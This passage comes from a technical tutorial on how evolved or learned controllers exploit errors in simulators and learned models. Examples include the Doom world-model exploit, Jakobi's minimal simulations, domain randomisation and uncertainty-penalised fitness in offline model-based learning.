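3. Train a recurrent network, M, to predict the next $z$ and whether the player dies, based on the current $z$, the action and M's own memory.
4. Evolve a controller with M in place of the game.
5. Run the finished controller in the game.

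The controller was linear, so a weighted sum of its inputs determined which way to move. Ha and Schmidhuber evolved the 1,088 weights with *CMA-ES*, which draws candidates from a normal distribution, then shifts and reshapes the distribution towards those that scored best. Each generation had 64 controllers, and a controller's fitness was its average survival time over 16 rollouts in M.

In early experiments, the search found a controller whose movements kept the monsters in the model M from firing during some rollouts. If a fireball began to form, the controller's movements made it disappear. Movement has no such effect in the real game, so the controller had not learned to dodge.

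The controller's inputs made this exploit easier to find. Only 64 of them described the current frame, while the other 1,024 were the contents of M's memory. Inside the model, this memory, the frame and the action together determine how likely a monster is to fire next. The controller could read the memory and choose movements that changed it to make a fireball less likely. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to giving a player access to the internal memory of the game engine. In the real game, M still supplies the same inputs, but its memory only summarises what the player has seen and done, so changing it has no effect on the monsters.

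A controller's access to M's memory is harmless if the score comes from the real environment. In a car-racing game, Ha and Schmidhuber evolved a similar controller in the game itself, and adding M's memory to its inputs raised the average score from 632 to 906. Manipulating M's memory would have gained the controller nothing, because M did not determine what happened to the car.

To make the Doom exploit harder, they made the model more random. M predicts a mixture of five normal distributions, and the program draws the next frame from this mixture. Different parts of the mixture can represent different events, such as a monster firing or not firing. A setting called the *temperature*, $\tau$, controls how random the draw is. The usual method raises the probability of each part to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. If a monster has a 20 percent chance of firing at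 a temperature of 1, the chance is 23 percent at 1.15, 6 percent at 0.5 and about one in a million at 0.1.

The table gives the average survival times, with standard deviations, for controllers evolved at five temperatures:

| Temperature | In the model | In the game | Model minus game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 | 1,893 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 | 1,864 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 | 277 |
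| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 | −174 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 | −21 |
| Random policy | – | 210 ± 108 | – |
| Best earlier result | – | 820 ± 58 | – |

At a temperature of 0.10, the monsters in the model never fired, whatever the player did. Almost any policy would have survived, so selection did not favour dodging, and the winner did no better in the actual game than random movement. This result therefore shows a broken model more than an exploit. Ha and Schmidhuber don't say whether the same thing happened at 0.50. Running a random policy inside the model would help to check. If it also survived for about 2,000 steps, the evolved policy could have got its score without exploiting the model.

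Extra randomness makes the exploit harder because the controller has to steer M's memory precisely, and every random draw can push that memory off course. Fireballs then appear despite the controller's movements, and policies that dodge them survive longer. At 1.15 the model was harder than the game because its fireballs moved less predictably and the player sometimes died for no visible reason, so the controller did better in the game than in the model. At 1.30 the controller's average in the game was lower than at 1.15, but its results varied less.

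A designer could not have used the model scores to choose the temperature, because the controller that scored highest in the model did worst in the game. Ha and Schmidhuber found the best setting by testing in the game. The standard deviations describe the spread between runs of the game, not between repeated evolutionary searches, so the advantage of a temperature of 1.15 over 1.00 may be partly due to chance.

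### When the reward is right and the policy still fails

The Doom reward accurately described the task, which was to stay alive. The policy failed in the game because it had earned its reward through transitions the game doesn't have, such as a fireball vanishing when the player steps aside. Feldt's reward was also reasonable, since a good brake should put little stress on the aircraft, but his policies earned it through a transition in which an enormous force became zero.

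The designer writes the reward function $r(s_k,a_k,s_{k+1})$, but the model supplies the next state $s_{k+1}$. Checking the reward function therefore can't reveal that a policy is exploiting the model, because the function gives the right reward for a state that the real system would never have reached. The designer can penalise an exploit once someone notices it, but the model remains wrong and may allow others.

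Sims's first walking creatures had the opposite problem. Their fitness was their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds, and selection produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over. Some turned somersaults to keep moving. A real tower would also pick up speed as it fell, so the fault was in the fitness measure rather than the simulated physics. Sims corrected it by letting each creature settle before he measured its speed.

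A new reward can have its own loophole. Peter Krcah wanted to evolve creatures that jump, and first used the greatest height of the centre of gravity as their fitness. This sometimes produced tall towers that never moved. He then measured how far the block that started lowest rose from the ground. Some creatures evolved a heavy head on a long, thin pole. They kicked the foot of the pole upwards as they toppled head first, and scored almost ten times as high without jumping.

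### Telling a model error from a reward error

To find out whether a bad score comes from the reward or the model, the designer can run the same policy, with the same reward function, on the real system or a more accurate model. Only the transitions change, so a large drop in the score suggests that the original model is wrong. Somebody also has to watch the policy to check that it does the intended task.

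| Score after the change | What the policy does | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Drops sharply | Fails at the task | The model was wrong |
| Stays high | Fails at the task | The reward is wrong |
| Stays high | Does the task in an unexpected way | A legitimate solution |
| Drops sharply | Does the task, but less well than predicted | The model was too favourable, but the policy may be usable |

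Sims's twitching swimmers would lose their speed in a better simulator, while his falling towers would keep most of theirs. An experiment can have faults in both the model and the reward, so the designer should recheck the reward after repairing the model.

Dharna and colleagues also distinguish flawed objectives from flawed environments, but their classification sometimes depends on how the researchers fixed the problem. In one StarCraft II experiment, the trained players left the area where they controlled their units. The game's built-in player then took over and fought well, which increased the reward. The researchers changed the boundary rules, so Dharna and colleagues count the environment as flawed. They write that they would have blamed the reward if the researchers had instead penalised leaving the area. A rerun gives an answer that doesn't depend on the repair, provided the designer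 has decided which system the policy is for.

If a policy is meant to play the game itself, a bug in the game is part of the real system. Researchers at the University of Freiburg evolved a player for the Atari game Q*bert that found an unknown bug and raised the best known score from about 24,000 to nearly a million. The score would stay high in any rerun of that version of the game. If the designer wanted a player that progresses through the levels, the mistake was using the game's score as the reward.

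The test can miss a flaw if the better model shares it. For example, halving the time step reduces integration error but doesn't correct for missing air resistance. The test also requires the reward to use the same quantities in both runs. If the real machine lacks one of the sensors and the designer substitutes another, the reward changes as well as the dynamics.

Some drop in performance is also normal, since even the linear quadratic regulator did worse on the true cart and pole than on the network model. Testing a similar controller alongside the evolved policy shows how much of the drop is ordinary model error. A much larger drop for the evolved policy suggests that it exploits the model.

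Even a test on real hardware depends on its surroundings. Bird and Layzell evolved electronic circuits on a physical board to produce a steady signal at 25 kilohertz. One circuit earned a nearly perfect score, but an oscilloscope showed that its frequency fluctuated rapidly. The circuit was working as a radio receiver, using tracks on the board as an antenna to pick up signals from nearby computers. These signals were steady enough to score well over the two milliseconds that the fitness function sampled. Another test in the same laboratory would probably have given the same high score, but a test far from any computer would not have. The rerun should therefore match the conditions in which the policy will operate.

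### Warning signs during a run

A sudden jump in fitness is a good reason to inspect the policies. Krcah's pole-vaulters improved the score almost tenfold, and Feldt's brakes were nearly perfect from the start. In an experiment with GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty programs, many perfect solutions appeared at once because one program had deleted the files that held the correct answers, and the test then gave every program full marks. Saving the best policy of each generation lets the designer replay the policies from before and after the jump and see what changed.

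An estimate of the best possible score, made before the run, turns suspicion into a definite test. To stop an aircraft of mass $m$ and speed $v$ within a distance $L$, the brakes need an average force of at least

$$\frac{mv^2}{2L}$$

if nothing else slows it down. For 20 tonnes at 60 metres per second and a distance of 100 metres, that is 360,000 newtons. A simulated landing with almost no force can't be real, however well it scores. In the Doom experiment, survival times near the maximum of 2,100 were similarly suspicious when the best earlier controller had averaged 820 in the game.

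A smooth rise in fitness doesn't rule out an exploit. In the StarCraft experiment, the rewards went up as expected, and the researchers thought training was going well until they watched the players run away. Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis write that many cheating behaviours, such as exploding robots and unrealistic jumps, are easy to dismiss. Sims's web page *Evolved Virtual Creatures* points to a video with outtakes of the cheating he discovered.

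Slow progress can also expose an error in the simulator. Moriarty and Miikkulainen evolved controllers for a robot arm in a newly modified simulator, and the search took five times as long as before. The change had disabled the arm's main motor. The evolved controller still turned the arm by moving its elbow slowly away from the target and then whipping it back, so that inertia swung the whole robot round.

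For a learned model, the designer can log how far each simulated step is from the training data. One method is to scale every variable by its usual spread, then measure the distance from each state-action pair to the nearest recorded pair. Measuring the same distances for recordings held out from training gives the normal range. If a policy earns most of its reward at unusually large distances, its score depends mostly on the model's extrapolation. The distance must include actions as well as states because a policy can pass through familiar states while choosing actions that nobody recorded there, as the policy that never pushes can in the earlier pole example.

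A hand-built simulator has no training data, but its designer can log how deeply bodies sink into the ground, how far joints separate, and whether the simulated machine gains more energy than its motors supply. Twitching swimmers and vibrating robots would fail the energy check even if their movements looked plausible.

Extreme actions are worth checking for because they can take a model towards the edge of the range where it is accurate. Two useful measures are the share of steps at maximum force and the number of times the force changes direction. A high value doesn't prove that anything is wrong, since the fastest way to move a load is often to apply full force in one direction and then in the other.

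Changing the time step is an easy way to test a hand-built simulator. In the spring example, halving the step cuts the slow limb's energy gain from 4 to 2 percent a second, which would hardly affect a score, but it cuts the fast limb's growth from 51-fold to about sevenfold. If a policy's score changes that much, the score is a product of the integration method.

If the model is learned, the designer can run a similar test by training a second network on the same data from different random starting weights and running the policy on it. A large drop in score suggests that the policy relied on quirks of the first network. A stable score is less informative, because the two networks may share a bias. Rerunning the policy with new random seeds for the start states shows whether it was lucky. *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search* includes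 this check in the search by giving each policy its worst score over 5 to 50 seeds.

In that recent study, a language-model coding agent (Codex with GPT-5.5) proposed the outline of each control program, and an exhaustive search filled in the gaps. In one game, where pressing a button produces cheese for a mouse to collect, the method found a program that presses the button until the map is full and then gathers the cheese. The researchers had not expected this strategy, but it is legitimate. The programs were scored on the games they were written for, so the study could not show whether programs written this way exploit errors in a model of another system.

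Surprising policies are worth testing before rejecting them. Babak Hodjat's team evolved a set of rules for forwarding a signal. The set looked far too small to work, so they suspected an error in the fitness calculation. They tested the rules on every possible input, and all the answers were correct. The set was so small because the rules used the order in which the software applied them.

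## Adding noise and variation to a simulator

Repairing a simulator after each exploit removes only the flaws that somebody has noticed. A designer can also vary the simulator between trials, so a policy that depends on one version does badly on the others. Ha and Schmidhuber did something similar with a learned model by raising its sampling temperature. With a hand-built simulator, the designer has to decide what to vary and by how much.

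### Three levels of noise on a small robot

In *Noise and The Reality Gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995) tested how much noise a simulator should contain. They evolved controllers for the Khepera, a round robot 5.8 cm across with two wheels and eight infra-red sensors that can detect nearby objects and measure light. They fitted the simulator's equations to measurements from the real robot and measured the random fluctuations in its sensors and motors.

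In one task the robot had to drive around a 50 cm square arena without hitting the walls or four cardboard cylinders. In the other it had to approach a desk lamp. The controllers were small neural networks, evolved with no noise, with the measured level, or with double that level. Each combination of task and noise level had five searches. Jakobi and colleagues then ran the networks on the real robot and gave each one two marks out of ten, one for its behaviour in simulation and one for how closely the real behaviour matched it. These are the averages:

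| Task | Noise in the simulator | Quality in simulation | Match on the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding obstacles | None | 4.0 | 6.2 |
| | As measured | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| | Double | 4.8 | 6.8 |
| Seeking light | None | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| | As measured | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| | Double | 5.8 | 5.4 |

The measured noise level got the best marks in every comparison, but the marks are subjective and overlap between groups. In the light task, for example, the marks for the match ranged from 4 to 8 without noise and from 6 to 10 at the measured level.

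One obstacle avoider evolved in the noiseless simulator always turned exactly 90 degrees, so it went round the simulated arena indefinitely and scored highly. The real robot never turned by exactly the same angle twice, so it left this circuit and hit objects on the side where its network could not detect them.

A light seeker evolved in the simulator with double noise failed for the opposite reason. Its network used two light sensors, each of which drove the wheel on the other side. When the robot faced the lamp, neither sensor received quite enough light to turn its wheel. The search had exploited the simulator's noise, which occasionally pushed both readings over the threshold at once and drove the robot forwards. The real robot had too little noise for this, so it jittered from side to side, crept towards the lamp and sometimes backed into the wall.

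Sofge and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that found that too much noise is better than too little, because it encourages more general solutions. The failed light seeker shows that this is not always true.

### Minimal simulations

Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, traced that failure to the fact that the extra noise was present in every trial, so a policy could count on it. He proposed varying the simulator between trials, and used this to justify much cruder simulators. His method has three steps:

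1. Choose the *base set*, the interactions between robot and surroundings that the task requires, and model only these.
2. Identify the *implementation aspects*, which are features that the program needs in order to run but that have no basis in reality. Vary them so much from trial to trial that no policy can score reliably by using them.
3. Vary the base set as well, by enough to cover the errors in modelling it but not so much that good policies fail to evolve.

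A policy's fitness is its average score over several trials. A policy that relies on an implementation aspect will do well in some trials and badly in others, and should eventually lose to one that ignores that aspect. Each trial should still include sensor noise, because the real robot has it too, but the noise level should change between trials. The light seeker would then have stalled in the trials with less noise.

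Jakobi tested the method on a Khepera in a T-shaped maze. The robot passes a light on its left or right, and at the junction it must turn towards the side where the light was. His simulator was about 300 lines of code and had no junction. When the robot reached the end of one straight corridor, the program turned it by 90 degrees and placed it in the middle of another. The robot's sensors reach only about 8 cm, so this resembles a junction except for the wall behind the robot, where the real maze has an opening. Jakobi therefore treated the readings from that stretch of wall as an implementation aspect, making them high in some trials, low in others and random in the rest.

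The program also drew a new corridor width (13 to 23 cm), corridor length (40 to 60 cm) and starting angle for each trial. To vary the base set, it made the wheels drift and changed the distances at which the sensors responded. Each score was an average over ten trials, with a bonus of 100 points for every correct turn.

The search took about four hours and simulated more than 17 months of robot time. Jakobi ran one of the resulting networks on the real robot 60 times, and it turned the right way every time. Twenty of those trials were in a corridor 11 cm wide, narrower than any in the simulator.

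In Jakobi's second experiment, a robot with a camera had to drive to a white triangle rather than a white square, under lamps that flashed at different rates. Controllers that colleagues had evolved on the robot itself were about 80 percent reliable in suitable steady light but failed completely under the flashing lamps. Jakobi's simulator hardly modelled light. A camera pixel aimed at a white shape returned a brightness between 14 and 15, one aimed at the black wall returned anything from 0 to 13, and one aimed at the floor or ceiling returned anything from 0 to 15. Depending on the trial, these values changed over time, changed as the robot turned, or stayed constant. The evolved network reached the triangle in 195 of 200 real trials under the flashing lamps.

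Each of these results comes from many trials of a single network, so the results show that the two networks were robust, but not how often the method produces such a network. The variation also made the search harder. Jakobi first tried the type of network his colleagues had used, but repeated runs produced no reliable controller, so he switched to another type. In a minimal simulation, the search also cannot use helpful real-world features that the designer left out.

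### How much variation is enough?

Jakobi's method requires enough variation for a policy to transfer, but not so much that the search fails. It doesn't specify the amount, though Jakobi suggests starting from what the designer knows about the simulator's inaccuracies. *Crossing the Reality Gap* (2013) objects that the technique often takes many experiments and much fine-tuning of the simulator, the work that researchers hope to avoid by using an optimisation algorithm.

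Theory offers little help for most control problems because the known bounds on the loss between simulator and reality all assume a finite set of actions, according to *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026). The paper applies randomised simulation to a cart and pole, where these bounds don't apply because the force on the cart can take any value within its limits.

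Legged robots are a harder test than wheeled ones because their motion depends on contact with the ground. *Running Across the Reality Gap* (Jakobi, 1998) evolved a controller for a robot with eight legs and sixteen motors, using a simulator that didn't model friction or collisions. The simulator calculated the speed of each side of the robot by adding up the movements of the legs on that side, with more weight given to legs nearer the ground. This is physically wrong, since a raised leg can't push. But the fastest policy under this rule lowers the legs that are pushing and raises the ones that are returning, which is a proper walk. Penalties discouraged the robot from tipping over or dragging its belly. Jakobi didn't need to model collisions between legs because they never happen when the robot walks well.

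Jakobi reports that the controllers made the real robot walk, turn away from obstacles and back off after a collision. He gives no measurements, because the robot had no sensors to record the positions of its legs. He also added no random variation, because the differences between simulated and real walking were too small to matter. The experiment therefore supports modelling only the successful behaviour, but it does not show how much to randomise.

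Jakobi acknowledges that the approach may be useless when designers can't tell in advance which dynamics successful behaviour will involve. It suits a walk that keeps several feet on the ground, but would be much harder to apply to a gallop, because each stride depends on impact forces that even full physics engines approximate poorly.

### Errors that sensors share

The right amount of noise may not be enough if the noise has the wrong structure. Simulators traditionally give each sensor an independent error. Meeden (*Bridging the gap between robot simulations and reality*, 1998) checked this assumption by recording two light sensors for a minute, placed an inch apart and with separate circuit boards and batteries. With a bulb two feet away, the correlation between their readings was 0.85, but at one foot it was 0.05. In ordinary room light, it was 0.76 with the ceiling lights on and 0.98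 with them off.

Correlation between sensor errors changes which policies cope well with noise. Suppose each sensor's error has a standard deviation of $s$. If the errors are independent, averaging three sensors reduces the error to $0.58s$, while subtracting one sensor from another raises it to $1.41s$. If the sensors share the same error, averaging doesn't reduce it, but subtraction removes it. A simulator with independent noise can therefore favour policies that average their sensors over policies that compare left and right sensors, even if comparing would work better on the robot.

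Meeden's noise model adds two errors to the value $b_n$ that sensor $n$ would return without noise:

$$s_n=b_n+D+I_n$$

The program draws $D$ once for a whole group of sensors, within $\pm d$ percent of their average value. It draws $I_n$ separately for each sensor, within $\pm i$ percent of that sensor's value. If the sensors have similar readings, the correlation between the noise in any two of them is about $d^2/(d^2+i^2)$, which is 0.94 for $d=8$ and $i=2$, and 0.06 for $d=2$ and $i=8$.

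She compared the two kinds of noise on a Khepera robot that had to keep turning towards a light while a program repeatedly turned it away from its heading. One simulator used independent errors of up to 5 percent, and the other used 3 percent shared error and 2 percent independent error. She ran ten searches in each simulator, tested the best network from each search on the real robot, and then continued evolving it there.

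Both groups' scores dropped sharply when the networks were first run on the robot. The group with independent noise lost more, but the difference was not statistically significant. After further evolution on the robot, the group with shared noise averaged 0.795 out of 1, against 0.763 for the other, a statistically significant difference. At a total noise level of 10 percent, the two noise models performed about equally. Shared noise thus gave a better starting point for evolution on the robot at one noise level, but the study did not show that it improves direct transfer.

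Even that gain may be due to lower overall noise rather than correlation. The simulator with shared noise combined two independent errors of up to 3 and 2 percent, which partly cancel, so their sum has a standard deviation 28 percent smaller than that of a single error of up to 5 percent. In Meeden's results, less noise went with better final scores under both models.

### Using a second simulator

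A second simulator can expose errors that no setting of the first one would reveal. Eaton (2016), in *Bridging the Reality Gap*, used two to evolve a kick for the Nao, a humanoid robot 58 cm tall. Each candidate was a sequence of four poses for the whole body, with a duration for each pose. The fitness was

$$f=(1+d)\times100\,t$$

where $d$ is the distance the ball travelled forwards and $t$ is the time the robot stayed upright, up to five seconds. Eaton evolved the kicks in a simulator called V-REP, then tried the results in another, Webots, which used a different physics engine.

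To check whether this second test predicts success on the robot, he randomly picked ten kicks that had each been the best of their generation in one search. All ten were effective in V-REP.

| Result in Webots | Kicks | Result on the real Nao |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | 5 | 4 stable, 1 failure |
| Fell once or wobbled badly | 3 | 1 effective but unstable kick, 2 falls |
| Consistently unstable | 2 | 2 unstable |

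Testing only the five kicks that were stable in Webots would have raised the share of stable kicks on the robot from four in ten to four in five. The sample is small, the kicks are related, and Eaton ran them more slowly on the robot to protect it. But the second simulator took little extra computing because it ran only a few finished kicks.

Eaton contrasts this with work by Boeing and Bräunl, who tested every candidate on several physics engines during the search and combined the results into one fitness score. That method can steer the search away from kicks that work in only one engine, but every candidate takes several times as much computing. It can also favor kicks that rely on errors the engines share. In Eaton's method, Webots doesn't influence the search, so it is a more independent check, though it can still miss an error that both simulators share. Eaton suspects that the robot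 wobbled after one successful kick because both simulators had the wrong friction for the floor.

### Randomising physical parameters

Present-day robot learning applies Jakobi's third step to full physics engines under the name *domain randomisation*. Let $\xi$ stand for the simulator's uncertain parameters, such as masses, friction and delays, and let $p$ be the distribution from which the program draws them. The fitness of a policy is then its average score over the draws:

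$$\tilde F_p(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p}\big[\tilde F(\pi;\xi)\big]$$

Most of this work trains neural networks by reinforcement learning, but the same average can serve as the fitness of an evolved equation.

The ranges vary widely between projects. For a four-legged robot, *ODYSSEY* (2025) draws friction coefficients from 0.4 to 2.0 and multiplies the motor gains, which set how strongly the motors correct an error, by 0.8 to 1.2. For a walking humanoid, *Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning* (2026) draws static friction from 0.3 to 1.6, but varies the stiffness gain of the joints from 80 to 500, more than a factor of six. Different robots need different ranges, so a designer can't simply copy them from another project.

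*Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) reports randomising fewer parameters than a comparable project, but over wider ranges. Varying the motor gains had no clear benefit and did not improve success on the real robot. The paper describes this as a heuristic finding for its own case, but the result suggests that a parameter isn't worth randomising just because it is uncertain.

The researchers also found a fault in how the software drew friction values. The static coefficient must be at least as large as the dynamic one, so the default method drew both independently and lowered the dynamic value to match the static one whenever it was larger. If both have the same uniform range, this makes them equal in half of all draws, so they changed the method to cover the possible pairs more evenly.

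Wider ranges can also make a policy too cautious. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends measuring as much as possible on the real system first, then randomising only around the remaining uncertainty. *GOTT* (2026) follows this order for robot hands. It measured the motor gains on the physical hands, but still varied the stiffness gain from half to double the measured value.

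Software can also set the ranges. *Physical AI: Concepts, Techniques, and Challenges* (2026) describes *automatic domain randomisation*, which widens a range whenever the policy performs well enough within the current one. But the resulting range reflects how much variation the policy can tolerate, which may be more or less than the simulator's error. As *Physical AI: A Survey of Models, Learning, Systems, and Open Challenges* (2026) points out, no range makes up for contact effects that the simulator doesn't model.

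### What a range buys and costs

The one-number system $x_{t+1}=a\,x_t+u_t$ from the section on ranking errors shows the trade-off. The real system has $a=1.05$, the model has $a=0.95$, and the policy is $u_t=-k\,x_t$. The designer scores each policy by its average or worst cost across three versions of the model. The last column shows the chosen policy's cost if the original model were right.

| Values of $a$ in the simulator | Score | Chosen $k$ | Cost on the real system | Cost if $a$ were 0.95 |
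|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 only | – | 0.058 | 46 | 6.5 |
| 0.90, 0.95, 1.00 | Average | 0.075 | 29 | 6.7 |
| | Worst | 0.095 | 21 | 7.1 |
| 0.85, 0.95, 1.05 | Average | 0.120 | 18 | 7.8 |
| | Worst | 0.153 | 17 | 9.2 |
| 0.75, 0.95, 1.15 | Average | 0.245 | 20 | 13.9 |
| | Worst | 0.305 | 23 | 17.6 |

The narrowest range greatly reduces the real cost even though it doesn't contain the true value. The widest range does contain it, but leads to stronger corrections than necessary. Scoring by the worst case works best for the two narrower ranges because the real system lies at or beyond their least stable end. If the original model had been right, scoring by the worst case would have given a higher cost than scoring by the average in every row.

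### A procedure for a new simulator

1. **Choose the parameters.** Measure what can be measured. Then take a reasonably good policy and change the remaining parameters one at a time. Randomise those that change its score noticeably within their plausible limits. Add any feature that exists only to make the program run, and vary it as widely as possible. Repeat the check on later winners, because a new policy may depend on something that the first one didn't use.

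2. **Set the ranges.** Start with the spread of repeated measurements, or with the likely error of an estimate. Keep related parameters together, as with the two friction coefficients. If no good policy evolves, the ranges may be too wide, but the form of the policy may also be too limited, as in Jakobi's camera experiment. For a learned model, the recorded data can also supply an estimate of the uncertainty.

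3. **Draw each value as often as it really changes.** *Physical AI: Concepts, Techniques, and Challenges* gives this rule, which agrees with Jakobi's distinction between variation within and between trials. A robot's mass should stay fixed during a trial, while sensor noise should change at every step. *Evolution of Collective Behaviors for a Real Swarm of Aquatic Surface Robots* did both, drawing the boats' maximum motor speed once per trial and sensor errors at every step, and also simulated water currents.

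4. **Choose the number of samples.** Jakobi used eight or ten trials per policy. The boat study used ten, then retested the best controller of each generation in 100. If a policy fails in a tenth of all conditions, ten random trials miss the problem 35 percent of the time, and thirty miss it 4 percent of the time. Giving all policies in a generation the same draws makes the comparison fairer, and new draws for the next generation prevent children from inheriting their parents' luck.

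5. **Choose the average or the worst case.** The average is the usual choice, and it works well if failure costs many points, like a wrong turn in Jakobi's maze. The worst case is safer if a single failure would damage the machine. But if the range includes conditions that no policy can handle, such as a floor too slippery to walk on, every policy gets the same terrible score and selection has nothing to work with. Averaging the worst fifth of the trials is a compromise, though it takes more trials.

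6. **Measure what the variation costs.** Evolve a second policy on the simulator with all parameters at their best estimates. Compare the two policies there, and again on settings outside the ranges used in the search. The first comparison shows how much performance the robust policy gives up if the estimates are right, and the second shows how much protection it offers if they are wrong.

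## Using the model's own uncertainty in the fitness

A designer who randomises a hand-built simulator has to decide how far off each parameter might be. With a learned model, the recordings supply part of the answer, because predictions are least certain where there were few similar transitions to learn from. The fitness can then be reduced for policies that score well by going to such places:

$$\tilde F_\lambda(\pi)=\tilde F(\pi)-\lambda\,U(\pi)$$

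Here $U(\pi)$ is the uncertainty summed over the policy's rollout, and $\lambda$ is a weight. True fitness is $\tilde F(\pi)-\Delta(\pi)$, so $\lambda U$ is an estimate of the fitness gap $\Delta$.

### Two ways to estimate uncertainty

A Gaussian process gives a mean and a variance for each prediction. Suppose its only data is one noiseless transition at a distance $d$ from the present state and action. The unit of distance is the *length scale*, roughly how far one can move before outcomes stop being similar. The variance of the prediction is then

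$$\sigma^2\left(1-e^{-d^2}\right)$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance before any data. The standard deviation is $0.1\sigma$ at a tenth of a length scale, $0.8\sigma$ at one and $0.99\sigma$ at two, where the recorded transition hardly helps any more. A *Bayesian neural network* gives a similar spread. It has a probability distribution over its weights, and the designer compares the predictions of several networks drawn from that distribution.

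An *ensemble* is a cheaper alternative. The designer trains perhaps five networks on the same recordings from different starting weights, or on different random samples of the recordings. The networks agree near the data because they all had to fit it, but nothing forces them to agree elsewhere. One measure of their disagreement is the largest distance between any two predictions,

$$D(s,a)=\max_{i,j}\,\lVert f_i(s,a)-f_j(s,a)\rVert$$

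These estimates are meant to capture uncertainty due to a lack of data, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes from randomness in the system itself. If a valve responds erratically, collecting more recordings will not make its next position predictable. Penalizing that randomness would steer policies away from states that the model describes correctly.

Disagreement between networks is only a rough guide to their error. Spieler and Behnke (2026), in *Dream-MPC*, tested this on a simulated running dog, using five networks that predicted the future return. The rank correlation between the networks' disagreement and their error was between 0.46 and 0.68, depending on how the dog chose its actions. High disagreement was a better sign of poor performance than of prediction error, with a correlation between disagreement and performance of −0.80 to −0.93.

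### Errors that all the models share

Neither estimate detects an error that every model makes. If a sensor reads two degrees too high, or the machine has worn since the recordings, all members of an ensemble learn the same wrong dynamics and their predictions agree.

The earlier pole example shows how easily this can happen. The true motion was $\ddot\theta=12\theta-1.5a$, and every recording came from the controller $a=10\theta+2\dot\theta$. For any number $b$, the model

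$$\ddot\theta=(10b-3)\,\theta+(2b-3)\,\dot\theta-b\,a$$

fits those recordings perfectly. The truth is $b=1.5$, and the model without an action term is $b=0$. If the designer trains several such models by gradient descent from random starting weights, each ends up with its own value of $b$. They then disagree about a policy that never pushes, as they should.

But designers often add a small penalty on squared weights to prevent overfitting. Among all the perfect fits, this penalty selects the one with the smallest coefficients, $b\approx0.34$, whatever the starting weights. Every member then predicts that an unattended pole, starting at rest, leans only 44 percent further after 2.5 seconds, so their disagreement is zero even though the real pole would have fallen. A Gaussian process can fail similarly if its length scales are fitted to the data. Since the recordings can be explained without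 the action, the fit may give the action a very long length scale, and the process will then assign low uncertainty to actions that nobody tried.

### Five ways to use the estimate

**Average over several models.** The designer scores each policy on $M$ ensemble members and takes the mean,

$$\bar F(\pi)=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\tilde F_m(\pi)$$

A policy that exploits a quirk of one member of the ensemble gains only a fraction of the benefit. Each rollout should use a single member throughout, because a real model error doesn't change from step to step. A speed error of 0.01 units per step adds up to 1 unit over 100 steps if it stays constant, but only to about 0.1 units if it is drawn independently at each step, because the errors mostly cancel.

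**Subtract a penalty at each step.** Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, replace the reward with

$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a)$$

where $u$ is the uncertainty of the model's prediction. They derive this from an exact formula for the fitness gap. Let $V^\pi(s)$ be the return that the policy would earn on the real system from state $s$. For a long discounted rollout in the model,

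$$\Delta(\pi)=\sum_{t}\gamma^{t+1}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[V^\pi\big(\tilde g(s_t,a_t)\big)-V^\pi\big(g(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big]$$

Each term compares the return the policy would earn on the real system from the model's next state with the return it would earn from the true next state. If $u$ is never smaller than the model's error, and $\lambda$ is large enough to convert that error into the largest loss of return it could cause, then $\lambda U(\pi)$ is at least as large as the gap in either direction. The penalised score is therefore never higher than the true fitness. This holds for all policies at once, so it still holds for the winner picked from a million candidates.

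The bound also limits what the penalty can cost. If $\hat\pi$ has the best penalised score, then for every other policy $\pi$,

$$F(\hat\pi)\ \ge\ \tilde F_\lambda(\hat\pi)\ \ge\ \tilde F_\lambda(\pi)\ \ge\ F(\pi)-2\lambda U(\pi)$$

The winning policy should therefore be nearly as good as the controller that produced the recordings, because the model has plenty of data on that controller's behaviour.

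In practice the guarantee doesn't apply. With rewards between −1 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.97, the theory requires a $\lambda$ of about 32, and nobody has an error estimate that is guaranteed never to be too small. Yu and colleagues set $\lambda$ by hand. For the error estimate, they trained an ensemble in which each network predicts a normal distribution, and used the largest standard deviation any member predicted. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) points out that this measures predicted randomness. Later work has tried other measures based on ensembles.

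**One option is to end the rollout in unknown regions.** *MOReL* (2020) divides state-action pairs into known and unknown. In the practical version described in *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a pair counts as unknown if $D(s,a)$ exceeds a threshold. A policy that enters an unknown pair goes to an extra state called HALT, which it can't leave, and receives a reward of $-\kappa$.

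The size of $\kappa$ matters. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also ends rollouts in unreliable regions, but with a reward of zero from then on. In the cart-pole task of Hein and colleagues, where no reward is above zero, that rule would let a policy avoid all further penalties by entering such a region. The designer should instead give a reward of −1 for every remaining step, the same as for a fallen pole.

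A threshold also penalizes one risky step as heavily as fifty. Yu and colleagues prefer a gradual penalty because it lets a policy take a few uncertain actions and then return to familiar states.

**Worst member.** The fitness is the policy's lowest score across the ensemble, $\min_m\tilde F_m(\pi)$, so a policy has to do well on every model. Adding members makes the search more cautious, since the lowest score tends to drop as the ensemble grows. One badly trained network can determine the result of every tournament if it gives every policy its lowest score.

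Starting short rollouts from recorded states limits how far the model can drift from its data. The safe horizon from the section on ranking errors sets a strict limit on their length. To account for late failures, the designer can add an estimate of the return after the last step. All policies need the same number of steps, because if uncertain rollouts stopped early in a task with negative rewards, the most uncertain policies would collect the fewest penalties.

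### How the penalty weight changes the winner

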